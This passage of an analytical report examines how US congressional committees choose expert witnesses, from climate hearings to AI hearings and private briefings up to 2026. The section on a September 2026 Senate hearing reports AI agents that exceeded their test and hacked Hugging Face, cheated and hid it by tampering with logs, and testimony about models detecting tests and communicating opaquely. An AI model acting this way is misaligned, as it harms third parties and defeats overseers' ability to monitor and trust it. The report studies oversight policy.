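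Classifying witnesses by employer does not show which views a committee hears. Most of the same five sceptics would count as research witnesses in Ban and colleagues' data, so a committee could raise its share of researchers by inviting only them.

In September 1995, the month the OTA closed, a House Science subcommittee chaired by Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, held a hearing on whether the government had distorted the science of ozone depletion. The Senate had ratified the treaty to protect the ozone layer in 1988 by 83 votes to 0. John Doolittle, another California Republican, said he had found no consensus on the problem. Lynn Rivers, a Michigan Democrat, asked which peer-reviewed articles he had read, and he referred her to Singer, who was about to testify. When she replied that Singer did not publish in peer-reviewed journals, Doolittle refused to get into "a mumbo-jumbo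 of peer-reviewed documents" and said scientists were afraid to contradict an established position.

The full Science Committee was one of the two committees studied to test the effect of the OTA's closure. Some of the fall in its research witnesses may therefore be due to its new leaders' suspicion of academic scientists rather than to the closure.

Later hearings show a similar slant. *Defeating cap-and-trade* (Nanko and Coan, 2024) studied climate hearings from 2003 to 2010, the years before Congress gave up on a bill to cap carbon emissions and let companies trade permits. It found that scientists who rejected the consensus were over-represented and climate contrarians had disproportionate access to the committees that mattered most for the bill. The contrarians' presence also rose with the fossil fuel industry's spending on lobbying and campaign contributions. This correlation does not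 show that the money bought invitations, because companies also give to members who already agree with them.

Most scientists who gave Congress their view during these decades said that the planet was warming and that people were at least partly responsible, even when Republicans chose the witnesses. Members who insisted that scientists were evenly divided had usually heard otherwise, but they could still cite the few experts who were willing to disagree.

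### The House Science Committee, March 2017

On 29 March 2017 the House Science Committee heard four witnesses on climate science. Its Republican majority, led by Lamar Smith of Texas, had invited Judith Curry, a climatologist; John Christy, who measures atmospheric temperature from satellites at the University of Alabama in Huntsville; and Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who studies the costs of disasters. The Democrats had invited Michael Mann, a climate scientist at Pennsylvania State University.

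DeSmog's *House Science Committee Hearing Pits Three Fringe Climate Deniers Against Mainstream Climate* (2017) quotes Eddie Bernice Johnson, the House Science Committee's senior Democrat, complaining that Republicans "repeatedly call in a handful of preferred witnesses". According to Eos, a magazine for earth and space scientists, the Democrats issued a report accusing the majority of giving a platform to fringe science and the oil and gas industry. Mother Jones' *A Scientist Just Spent 2 Hours Debating the Biggest Global Warming Deniers* (2017) quotes Mann telling the committee that congressional inquiries into scientists who publish on warming were meant "to cause scientists to retreat". If he was right, scientists who expect an investigation may decline to testify at later hearings.

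Johnson's complaint about the ratio was fair, because a viewer who knew nothing else would have concluded that three in four experts doubted the mainstream account. But DeSmog, a website that campaigns against climate misinformation, was wrong to treat the three as one kind of witness. Pielke accepted that people were warming the planet and disputed a narrower claim, that climate change had already made disasters more expensive. Six years earlier, DeSmog's own *Get Ready for More Congressional Doubt-Mongering on Climate* (2011) had called Christy "not a climate denier", but someone who questioned how serious the problem would be.

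The minority party's right to call witnesses can correct false balance or create it. In 2017, Democrats used it to call the mainstream scientist. A few years earlier, when Democrats held the majority, Republicans had used it to have people with no training in climate science testify alongside leading researchers, according to Inside Climate News' *In Congressional Hearings, Amateurs Invited to Confuse Climate Science*.

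Democrats also held their own hearing in response to Smith's hearings, as Scientific American's *Democrats Hold Alternative Hearing on Climate Change* reported. They could invite whomever they liked, but the hearing was unofficial, so the experts' evidence did not become part of a committee's published hearings.

### Serious dissenters and convenient ones

A dissenter can be both serious, judged by how he or she handles evidence, and convenient, judged by why the chair sent the invitation. Christy helped to build one of the main satellite temperature records. When other researchers found an error in it in 2005, he and his colleague corrected it, as serious scientists do, which increased the warming it showed. Smith's majority still had a political reason to invite him in 2017.

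How a witness responds to unwelcome results is therefore a better test than a label. In March 2011 the same committee, again under a Republican chairman, invited Richard Muller, a Berkeley physicist who had criticised climate researchers and was rebuilding the global temperature record to see whether they had got it wrong. He told the members that his early results showed a warming trend very similar to the one other groups had found. A committee can look for witnesses like him by asking each candidate beforehand what finding would change their mind.

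Rivers's question about peer review is a reasonable start but not a sufficient test. Richard Garwin would have failed it when he warned Congress about the supersonic airliner in 1970, because his evidence came from contracts and engineering data rather than journals. Doolittle was also partly right, since a profession can be slow to publish people who contradict it. A committee can address both problems by asking unpublished critics for data and calculations that a rival can check, and treating their testimony as opinion if they have none.

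Committees should also ask who funds their witnesses' research. House disclosure forms do not require witnesses to list the companies or foundations that fund their research. McCright and Dunlap had to piece together the five sceptics' links to think tanks from the think tanks' own publications and events.

Most panels have four or five seats, too few to match the balance of expert opinion when dissenters are rare. If 97 specialists in 100 agree, a proportionate panel needs more than thirty of them for each dissenter. A committee can seat one witness from each side as long as somebody tells the members how few specialists share the dissenter's view and which points both sides accept. The Congressional Research Service or GAO's technology team could put that on one page before the hearing.

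A chair who wants a convenient witness has no reason to ask any of this, but members of the other party do. After a hearing, they could send the dissenter's strongest claim to the other witnesses in written questions, send the replies to the dissenter for a response, and ask the committee to print the whole exchange.

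## Public hearings on AI in the US Congress, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months several committees of Congress were holding hearings on AI. By 25 July 2023 the Senate Judiciary Committee alone had held five that year, according to *The Future is Here* (2023), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring. The two large data sets on congressional witnesses, by Ban and colleagues and by Rudra and colleagues, end in 2022, so they do not cover this period.

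The most useful hearings to follow are the six that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held under the title "Oversight of AI" between May 2023 and September 2024. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. They worked closely and sponsored bills together, so their witnesses did not split along party lines as House witnesses did in 2025.

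### Who testified

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed all six hearings, about 15 hours of testimony. She first listed each witness's affiliation and the interest they represented, such as the technology industry, academia, the media or government. She then read the testimony statement by statement, marked passages of one to six lines and grouped them into themes. She looked for beliefs about AI that the participants shared, especially those that presented the industry's interest as the public's. She illustrates each theme with quotations but does not count how often it came up.

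Leach describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but gives two totals that do not fit together. She writes that 21 people testified, and later that industry representatives were "ten of sixteen participants". Her appendix names every witness, and a recount gives these figures:

| Leach's category | Witnesses | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Technology industry only | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Christina Montgomery (IBM), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), William Dally (NVIDIA), Brad Smith (Microsoft), Zohaib Ahmed (Resemble AI), Ben Colman (Reality Defender), Rijul Gupta (Deep Media) | 8 |
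| Technology industry and research | Gary Marcus, Yoshua Bengio, Margaret Mitchell | 3 |
| Formerly technology industry | Helen Toner, William Saunders | 2 |
| Academia | Stuart Russell, Woodrow Hartzog, Jeff Jarvis | 3 |
| Media companies and associations | Danielle Coffey, Curtis LeGeyt, Roger Lynch | 3 |
| State government | David Scanlan | 1 |
| Academia, formerly civil society | David Evan Harris | 1 |
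| **Total** | | **21** |

The industry's share therefore depends on who counts as industry. It is 38 per cent if only the eight people Leach placed solely in industry are counted, 52 per cent if the three who also did research are added, and 62 per cent if the two who had left industry are added as well. The "ten of sixteen" figure may be left over from an earlier draft, since ten of the 17 witnesses at the first five hearings have an industry label.

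Even the middle figure overstates how much the panels favoured the companies. It includes Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had founded AI companies, and Bengio, one of the inventors of modern AI. Both of them asked the senators for strict regulation. Three of the eight pure industry witnesses ran small firms that make or detect synthetic voices and images, and testified at a hearing on election deepfakes. Only five of the 21 witnesses represented a large AI developer or supplier.

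The series also covers only one subcommittee. At a House science committee hearing on AI in June 2023, two of the five witnesses came from a company or an investment firm (witness list in Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). A proper count would cover every committee and record each witness's argument and employer.

### Three industry narratives

Leach finds that senators shared three beliefs voiced by industry witnesses: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are building it in line with American values. She calls the last belief AI nationalism. In her view, the three together made it hard to argue for slowing AI down or limiting the companies' power.

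Her strongest evidence concerns AI's benefits. Altman told the senators that OpenAI's tools might one day help with climate change and curing cancer, but admitted that its current systems could not. Blumenthal later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caveat.

But she also quotes Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who valued artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that match or exceed people in every relevant way, at $14 quadrillion or more. She treats this as a sign that the hype had spread to academics. In the printed record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Russell immediately went on to cite Alan Turing's 1951 warning that people should expect such machines to take control. Most of Russell's statement was about how to prevent that.

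On inevitability, Leach quotes Dally of NVIDIA saying that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey using the same image. Booker spoke at the first hearing, in May 2023, before Dally testified at the third, in September. Leach leaves out Marcus's reply to Booker, recorded in the U.S. Senate transcript, that "there are more genies yet to come, from more bottles". Marcus gave the example of machines that can improve themselves, which did not yet exist. Booker answered "Understood" and asked Altman why OpenAI was a nonprofit.

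Leach's case on AI nationalism has the same problem with dates. Senator Chris Coons of Delaware raised concerns about AI that would strengthen the Chinese Communist Party at the first hearing, months before the testimony Leach quotes from two industry witnesses on competition with China and Chinese regulation. At the second hearing, in July 2023, Russell, an expert witness who had just visited China's main AI institutions, said Americans had "slightly overstated" the threat, because most Chinese systems at the time were inferior copies. Blumenthal answered with a joke about building a thinking machine in a country that does not let people think.

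The industry may still have shaped the senators' views before the hearings. Booker and Blumenthal both mentioned earlier conversations with Altman, and the transcripts don't record what senators learned in private. They contain exchanges in which senators and executives agreed, and experts on the same panels sometimes contradicted them.

The executives also disagreed with one another about regulation. Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI but not for the technology itself. Altman proposed a new agency that would license AI efforts above a certain scale and could revoke those licences. Amodei said new models should have to pass safety tests before release. Blumenthal also backed licensing. An agency that can revoke a licence can stop a company, which counts against Leach's claim that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider regulation to slow AI's development or limit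 the companies' power. Her suspicion still has some basis, because Marcus warned the senators that a heavy regulatory burden might keep out small companies and leave the market to the large ones.

### What happened to the call for a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published an open letter. It asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Three of the subcommittee's 21 witnesses, Marcus, Bengio and Russell, had signed the letter.

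Hawley raised the letter at the first hearing, on 16 May 2023, and asked each witness whether its signatories were right. Marcus corrected him, saying the letter called for a halt only to systems like a future GPT-5, not to all AI research. He said he had signed it "spiritually, not literally". He did not insist on a pause in training, but wanted developers to make a good case that their systems were safe before releasing them to something like 100 million people.

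Altman disagreed with the letter's framing. He said OpenAI had waited more than six months to release GPT-4 and was not yet training its successor. He asked what would happen after a six-month pause, and argued that developers should stop based on audits and safety standards rather than for a fixed period. Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical. Hawley asked her whether a pause would help people write the safety standards she wanted, but she did not really answer. He then said he preferred to let people harmed by AI sue the companies.

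The idea of a pause came up again on 25 July, when Bengio and Russell, who had both signed the letter calling for one, testified with Amodei. Neither signatory asked for a pause in his opening statement. Bengio wanted licences, independent audits and as much spending on safety as on making AI more capable. Russell wanted any system that broke the rules taken off the market, and a kill switch for any system that broke into other computers or copied itself.

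Blumenthal raised the pause himself while discussing how to train American workers for AI jobs. "I don't think it's going to happen," he said, and compared the industry to a gold rush without law enforcers. He then asked which countries were America's closest competitors. The Future of Life Institute had published a statement on the hearing that day, saying the federal government should have the power to impose a pause (Future of Life Institute, 2023, *Oversight of AI Principles for Regulation Statement*). The statement is not in the hearing record. The only document a member inserted in the record is a newspaper article about workers in Kenya who screened content for ChatGPT.

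The call for a pause therefore got through the first two of the four steps. The subcommittee invited people who had signed the letter, and the transcript clearly records what the letter called for. The best answer came from another witness, Altman, who asked what would follow the six months. That was a fair objection to a fixed pause, but less so to one that lasts until developers can show that a system is safe, which is close to what Marcus wanted.

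Blumenthal predicted that nobody would agree to a pause, although he chaired a subcommittee that could have drafted a bill to require one. He did not say that a pause would be harmful or unnecessary. The signatories made it easy for him to dismiss the idea, because they were now asking for licences and testing instead, probably because these seemed more achievable, and nobody on the July panel argued for the letter's original proposal.

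### Too much about catastrophe?

Critics also complain that these hearings included too many witnesses worried about an AI catastrophe. They argue that talk of superhuman machines flatters the companies trying to build them and distracts legislators from present harms such as discrimination and fraud. Leach does not count these witnesses, but she shares the concern about distraction.

The July 2023 hearing is the best evidence for this view. Amodei warned that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out biological attacks. Bengio spoke about losing control of superhuman AI, and Russell said that most of his work for a decade had been on how to control it. Nobody on the panel doubted that these dangers were serious, although some qualified researchers outside it did. When Blumenthal said that all three witnesses agreed superhuman AI was perhaps only a couple of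 years away, Bengio corrected him, saying it could take a few years or a couple of decades. A sceptic on the panel could also have questioned how serious the dangers were.

The rest of the series does not support the complaint. Near the end of the first hearing, Marcus said "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risk", and Altman agreed that the senators had spent most of their time on current risks. The hearings on journalism and election deepfakes covered harms already under way. Even counting Toner and Saunders along with the July panel, witnesses who came mainly to warn about very advanced AI filled about five of the 21 seats.

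The only witnesses at the sixth hearing, in September 2024, were insiders and critics of the AI companies. Toner had sat on OpenAI's board, and Saunders had worked at the company. Mitchell had done AI ethics research at Google, and Harris, who taught at Berkeley, had worked at Meta. This full hearing for critics weakens the claim that the industry dominated the series, but it came last, a year after Blumenthal and Hawley had written their plan for regulating AI. No company executive testified, so nobody from the firms had to respond to the critics' testimony.

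### What the senators did with the advice

Blumenthal gave a rare public account of testimony leading to a bill. At the July 2023 hearing, he said earlier panellists had told the subcommittee that Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what their users post, should not cover AI. "Based on that feedback", he said, he and Hawley had introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. The experts had some influence, but they were supporting an idea the chairman already liked. In May he had told witnesses that he advocated abolishing Section 230 about 15 years earlier.

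Blumenthal and Hawley's larger plan included more of what the experts wanted. It proposed licensing companies that develop high-risk AI and creating an independent oversight body, according to *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Blumenthal's office. Marcus, Altman, Bengio and Russell had all asked for some form of licensing. Blumenthal invited criticism of the plan "from any corner" and hoped for legislation by the end of 2023. He was still describing its principles to the insiders' panel in September 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. That Congress ended in January 2025 without passing the plan or the Section 230 bill.

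Senators Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in the next Congress, introducing the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would stop developers from releasing the most advanced models unless they took part in a federal testing programme. Marcus had proposed something similar in 2023 as a substitute for the six-month pause.

The subcommittee's witnesses therefore influenced what two senators proposed but not what Congress enacted. One reason may be that Blumenthal and Hawley were already convinced. The hearings gave them details and allies, but most of the colleagues whose votes they needed did not attend. Five senators were present on 25 July 2023, according to the printed record.

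### One critic on each panel, 2025

In 2025 the main dispute over AI in Congress was whether federal law should override the states' AI laws. House Republicans controlled the committees, and their hearings on the subject usually had one clear opponent of an override among four witnesses. That opponent was Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute on 21 May, when the other witnesses came from the R Street Institute, the US Chamber of Commerce and a venture capital firm, and Asad Ramzanali on 4 June.

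On 18 September 2025, a House Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing titled "AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?" Darrell Issa, the California Republican in the chair, opened by saying that America innovated, China duplicated and Europe regulated. He expected that it might be the last hearing before members began amending and voting on bills. The House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2026), the printed volume, lists the witnesses without saying which party called them. Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025), a law firm's summary, names the three witnesses called by Republicans, which implies that Democrats called the fourth.

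| Witness | Affiliation | Called by | Written questions from the chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Thierer | R Street Institute | Republicans | Yes |
| Kevin Frazier | University of Texas School of Law | Republicans | Yes |
| David Bray | Stimson Center | Republicans | Yes |
| Neil Richards | Washington University law school | Democrats | No |

None of the four witnesses worked for a technology company, so Leach's method, which classifies witnesses by employer, would count none of them as industry. Yet three of them wanted Congress to override state laws, as did much of the industry. Thierer, who had also testified in May, said Congress could suspend state AI rules in general, or block only those on the most advanced models or on biased algorithms. Classifying witnesses by employer would therefore understate support for the industry's position at this hearing. In 2023 it overstated that support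 because some critics on the panel had company ties.

The most technical objection came from a member, Hank Johnson of Georgia, the subcommittee's senior Democrat. He cited *Riegel v. Medtronic*, a Supreme Court case on medical devices, to explain that a federal law overriding a state's "requirements" normally also overrides duties that judges have developed through lawsuits. A ban on state AI laws could therefore stop the parents of a child harmed by a chatbot from suing for negligence, even in a state with no AI law. Some such parents attended the hearing. Two days earlier, Hawley had chaired a Senate hearing on children harmed by chatbots, and the following month he and Blumenthal introduced a bill to keep AI companions away from minors.

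Other critics appear in the record only through documents that members inserted, such as a letter from California's privacy agency and one from a coalition of civil rights groups. Johnson also inserted a letter from Republican governors about the ban in that year's budget bill, and a statement from Bria AI, an AI company that wanted to keep state laws. Issa inserted seven of the twelve documents, including the White House's AI plan and a speech by Vice President Vance.

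After the hearing, Issa sent written questions to the three Republican witnesses, and the committee printed their replies. The volume lists no written questions to Richards. The Democrats, who had called him, could have used written questions to get his detailed responses to the other three witnesses into print, but apparently did not.

The three-to-one split among the witnesses poorly reflected opinion in Congress. Eleven weeks before the hearing, all but one of the senators voting had backed removing the ban on state AI laws from the budget bill. The panel matched the House majority's aims, and a party preparing a bill has reason to ask for help in designing it. But its members would have been better prepared if they had questioned a Republican governor who opposed the ban, rather than only receiving the governors' letter.

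Later that year, Republican leaders tried to add a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill, but gave up in early December. Opponents of the ban had now won twice in Congress, despite being outnumbered on every panel. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

### The hearing on AI agents, September 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 30 September Hawley, now chairing a Senate homeland security subcommittee, held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. He said he had invited Altman, who declined to appear (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Altman had testified before Hawley in May 2023 and asked Congress to regulate his company.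 Witnesses can decline an invitation to testify, although Senate committees can also issue subpoenas.

Because OpenAI was absent, outsiders had to explain what its agents had done. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a test of their hacking skills. About 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. The agents also found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs.

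Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a small research non-profit, told the senators how limited this outside check was. METR could investigate only one of several incidents and had six days on OpenAI's premises. He compared the investigation to looking into one death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs.

In his opening statement (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*), Kokotajlo (2026) argued that the leading companies were trying to automate AI research, and guessed that there was about a 50 per cent chance of this happening by the end of 2028. People would then depend on explanations written by AI to know what their systems were doing. He said companies would find it harder to notice misbehaviour because AI systems increasingly know when someone is testing them, their written reasoning is becoming a less reliable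 guide to what they are doing, and they are getting good enough at hacking to hide what they have done.

Kokotajlo asked the government to require much more openness from AI companies and to move computing power away from the race to automate research. By his account, OpenAI and Anthropic each spend about half of their computing power on AI research and development. He gave the example of cutting that share to 10 per cent, which would free the rest for safety work and cheaper services. He did not say in his statement how much this would slow progress, but he said that if the policy was working, the trend towards automated research should visibly slow. His proposal is more useful to a senator than the open letter of 2023 because it does not depend on a date and it addresses Altman's question about what happens when a pause ends.

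Senators now argued about slowing AI development, an idea Blumenthal had set aside in a sentence. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, objected that China would not pause if the United States did. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, also worried about losing ground to China. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so tightly, would let rogue agents loose in its own economy. He asked Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, how soon AI systems would communicate in ways that people cannot follow. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied, meaning that researchers had already seen it happen. Asked how anyone could monitor such systems, he said there was no reliable solution yet. Senators could question the head of Apollo directly, whereas in 2025 Scott Perry had found no witness who could discuss the Apollo research he put into the record of a House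 hearing.

Three of the five witnesses Liu names came from organisations that study how AI might escape human control, and none came from an AI developer. By head count, this panel leaned further towards catastrophic risk than the 2023 series had. That was easier to justify after a real attack, and the other two witnesses discussed more ordinary problems. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, explained which existing laws might apply. Kurt Gaudette, from the industrial security company Dragos, said that AI was speeding up attacks on industrial systems rather than creating new kinds. He described an AI-assisted attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, that failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. The only important view missing was that of OpenAI, which had chosen not to attend.

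Hawley's main proposal, which he had also made to Altman in 2023, was that companies should pay for the damage their systems cause. Ohm supported it and wanted strict liability, under which victims need not prove negligence, when AI agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure.

Witnesses in 2023 had also given Congress advice directly relevant to the Hugging Face attack. Russell wanted a mandatory kill switch for two behaviours, one of which was breaking into other computers. When Blumenthal asked that July whether AI companies should have to report serious failures, all three witnesses nodded, and Amodei said he did not think such a requirement would hold back innovation. At the 2026 hearing Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, was still worried that policymakers did not know how many such incidents there were, because companies might never make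 them public.

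## Private briefings on AI for US lawmakers, 2023 to 2026

While Blumenthal and Hawley held AI hearings with public transcripts in 2023, other senators were taking advice on AI behind closed doors. Chuck Schumer of New York, then the Democratic majority leader, said in June that committee hearings were not enough for such a fast-moving technology and promised a series of "Insight Forums". Nine took place between September and December. Members of Congress have since held smaller private or informal sessions, some with the experts most alarmed about AI.

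### The nine Insight Forums

Schumer hosted the forums with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. No committee ran the forums, so the rules on minority witnesses did not apply, but both parties had a say because the four hosts chose the guests. Most sessions had about 20 guests and covered one or two subjects, such as elections or copyright, and reporters had to stay outside.

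More than 60 senators came to the first forum, on 13 September, to hear guests including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and Sam Altman. Only the hosts could ask questions aloud, and the other senators had to submit theirs in writing. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained about the restriction. Hawley stayed away, objecting that Congress was taking advice from monopolists and shutting out the public.

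Attendance at the Senate's AI Insight Forums soon fell. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, followed the whole series for the news site Tech Policy Press. On 6 December, only two senators besides the hosts came to any part of the forum on AI risk, and five came to the one on national security. A public hearing on similar dangers that July had drawn five senators in all, so holding the forums in private did not noticeably increase attendance.

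Of the 108 guests at the first six forums, Miller counted 44 from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities. The mix varied a good deal with the subject. Sorting the guests at the last two forums by their listed jobs gives these figures:

| Guests | AI risk | National security |
|---|---|---|
| Companies, investors and trade associations | 7 | 11 |
| Universities | 5 | 1 |
| Think tanks and other non-profits | 4 | 5 |
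| Trade unions | 1 | 1 |
| Retired officials and officers | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | **17** | **21** |

Even these figures understate industry's presence at the national security forum, because they count Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, as a non-profit guest. Only three of the 21 guests came from groups likely to challenge the Pentagon or its suppliers: the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Brennan Center for Justice and a union of professional and technical engineers. Schumer referred to China or its investors eight times in opening remarks of about 450 words, then put the first few questions to Schmidt. Several executives urged the government to make "big bets on AI". Matthew Biggs, the union's president, replied that this meant billions of dollars of taxpayers' money, which needed strict oversight.

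The risk forum was better balanced than its public counterpart in July, when Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell appeared on a panel with no sceptics. The forum included both men and several sceptics, among them Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and investor who had publicly dismissed the risk of extinction, and Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

Schumer began by giving each guest thirty seconds to state a "p(doom)", the probability that AI more capable than people would lead to catastrophe. Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how such AI could escape human control, put his in double digits. Several others said zero. Russell told Miller that almost all of them had a financial interest in the answer, and that he was a little surprised the senators had invited them. Russell had reason to suspect their motives, but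 a forum without them would have repeated July's mistake. The hosts could have handled the conflict of interest by asking guests to declare their investments, as witnesses at House hearings must declare federal contracts.

### Statements without a transcript

Senator Chuck Schumer's office posted the guests' written statements online but did not publish a transcript. For the risk forum, the office's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists statements from 15 of the 17 guests. It lists none from Huey-Meei Chang, a Georgetown University specialist on Chinese science, or Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO trade union federation, the only guest from a union.

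The forums gave some critics a better record than a hearing would have. The collection of statements on Schumer's site includes one by Janet Haven, who ran the research institute Data & Society. The institute also sent a statement to a House committee in 2025, but it does not appear in the printed volume. Schumer's site also has *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark* (2023), from the second forum in October. Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for an AI pause. On the day of the forum, he told reporters that lawmakers were not moving fast enough, according to the Washington Examiner's *Organizer of AI ‘pause’ letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough*.

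But guests wrote these statements in advance, so they contain none of the replies. For example, the official record doesn't show which guests answered zero or how they defended themselves against Russell's charge. Miller's interviews fill some of the gaps, but only with what guests chose to tell her.

Without a transcript, it is also hard to judge the hosts' accounts. In late November Young said he had expected more dispute over the role of government and that there had been no "very significant disagreements", but Miller's sources described several. Earlier that month Damon Hewitt, a civil rights lawyer, wanted AI tools tested before and after release because of the danger to Black voters, while Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thought existing laws already covered much of the problem. At a forum on liability the same day, guests disagreed over whether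 Section 230 should protect companies whose AI generates text. Young may have meant that the parties agreed more than he had feared, but later committees have only his summary and a journalist's.

### What reached the roadmap

In the summer of 2023 the four hosts arranged three educational briefings for senators, ending with the first classified briefing on AI for the whole Senate. In May 2024, as the Senate AI Working Group, they published a roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. They presented their work as a complement to that of the committees, since AI did not fit neatly under any single one. Their most concrete recommendation was to raise federal spending on AI research outside defence to at least $32 billion a year. On most other subjects they encouraged committees to consider or explore legislation.

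The hosts of the national security forum did not propose closing the exemptions for defense and intelligence agencies, which were the main criticism in the statements submitted to it. The Brennan Center had listed these agencies' exemptions under an earlier AI law and President Biden's 2023 executive order. The ACLU had warned of a "two-tiered approach", with firm safeguards for most of the government and sweeping exceptions for the agencies that work in secret. The closest the hosts came to addressing this was suggesting that committees consider writing the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons into law. They endorsed other guests' requests for faster security clearances for technical staff and more money for military AI.

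The hosts kept the warnings about advanced AI in a weaker form and left out licensing, which Bengio and Russell had requested in July. They urged companies to test their systems and not to release any that failed industry standards. They also asked committees to work out when the law should require testing before release, and to consult experts on the likelihood and dangers of artificial general intelligence.

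The hosts also diluted the advice of Cynthia Rudin, a Duke University computer scientist who attended the forum on transparency. She wanted a law against using "black box" models, whose reasoning people cannot follow, for high-stakes decisions unless nobody could build an understandable model that was equally accurate. The hosts acknowledged that opaque systems might be unacceptable where existing law requires a clear understanding of how a decision was made, but did not adopt her rule.

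Asking for more study was defensible in 2024, when there were few agreed tests for dangerous abilities. The hosts' bigger failing was not explaining their choices. Readers can't tell whether they thought licensing was unworkable, couldn't agree on it or left it to somebody else. A parliamentary committee required to reply to each main proposal would have had to give its reasons.

A coalition of civil society groups, including the AI Now Institute, responded with a "shadow report" titled *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat*. They argued that the hosts had favoured industry by putting public money ahead of enforceable protections, and proposed measures on subjects such as civil rights, workers' rights, privacy and the market power of the largest companies. The report brought together much of what the roadmap had left out, but because it was an outside publication, the senators could ignore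 it and no committee had to attach it to anything.

Schumer said in November 2023 that AI legislation would take months, not years. After the last forums, Rounds said it was time for the committees to step in, and the roadmap also left the bills to them. Neither the forums nor Blumenthal's public hearings had led to a general AI law by the time that session of Congress ended in January 2025.

### Candour against the record

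The best argument for private sessions is that cameras change how members behave. Ban and colleagues found that members often use their questions to researchers for political messages. A senator with no audience has less reason to do this and can ask basic questions without looking foolish. Guests may gain more, since an employee can admit a weakness in the company's safety testing that its lawyers would never allow in a public statement. Some details, such as how to exploit a software flaw, should not be public at all.

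There is some evidence that guests at the forums spoke more directly than witnesses do at hearings, where they usually have to wait for a member to ask them about one another's claims. Yaël Eisenstat of the Anti-Defamation League, a civil rights group, raised a report that Adobe had sold AI-generated images of the Israel-Gaza conflict, with one of Adobe's directors in the room. Adobe had labelled the images as synthetic, but she pointed out that a label does little once people start sharing an image. At the risk forum, guests quickly rejected the suggestion that companies warned about AI only to win rules that would keep out competitors.

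However, much of this benefit came from having rivals talk to each other, which does not require a private meeting. Because of the secrecy, nobody outside could correct a false claim, and a senator who missed the session could not catch up on the argument. The hosts could have published a summary of the main disagreements, with guests checking their own remarks first, and still kept most of the candour. If a subject was too sensitive even for that, a transcript released a year or two later would have helped the committees.

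### The House roundtable of April 2026

*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news article that Rep. Dave Min, a California Democrat, reposted on his website, describes a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power" that a House Oversight subcommittee held on 16 April 2026. Executives, academics and think tank staff met with members of both parties. The members spoke candidly even though the press could report what participants said.

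Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel believed the country might be engineering its own destruction. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the senior Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would set sensible limits before it was too late. John McGuire had asked every witness at the 2025 Oversight hearing whether America needed AI dominance. He now worried that an AI system might refuse on moral grounds to let the armed forces use lethal force.

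Crane got a clearer answer than Scott Perry had at the 2025 hearing. Robert Atkinson, the founder of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, said he did not think AI was going to kill people. He also said the government should fund safety research seriously because it needed to know much more about how the models work, which is in tension with his confidence. The article quotes no one on the panel who took the opposite view, though Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress ignored the national security concerns.

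A weakness of roundtables is that they are not formal hearings, so the rules on minority witnesses and disclosure do not cover them, and the committee does not have to print a transcript.

### The Sanders briefing of September 2026

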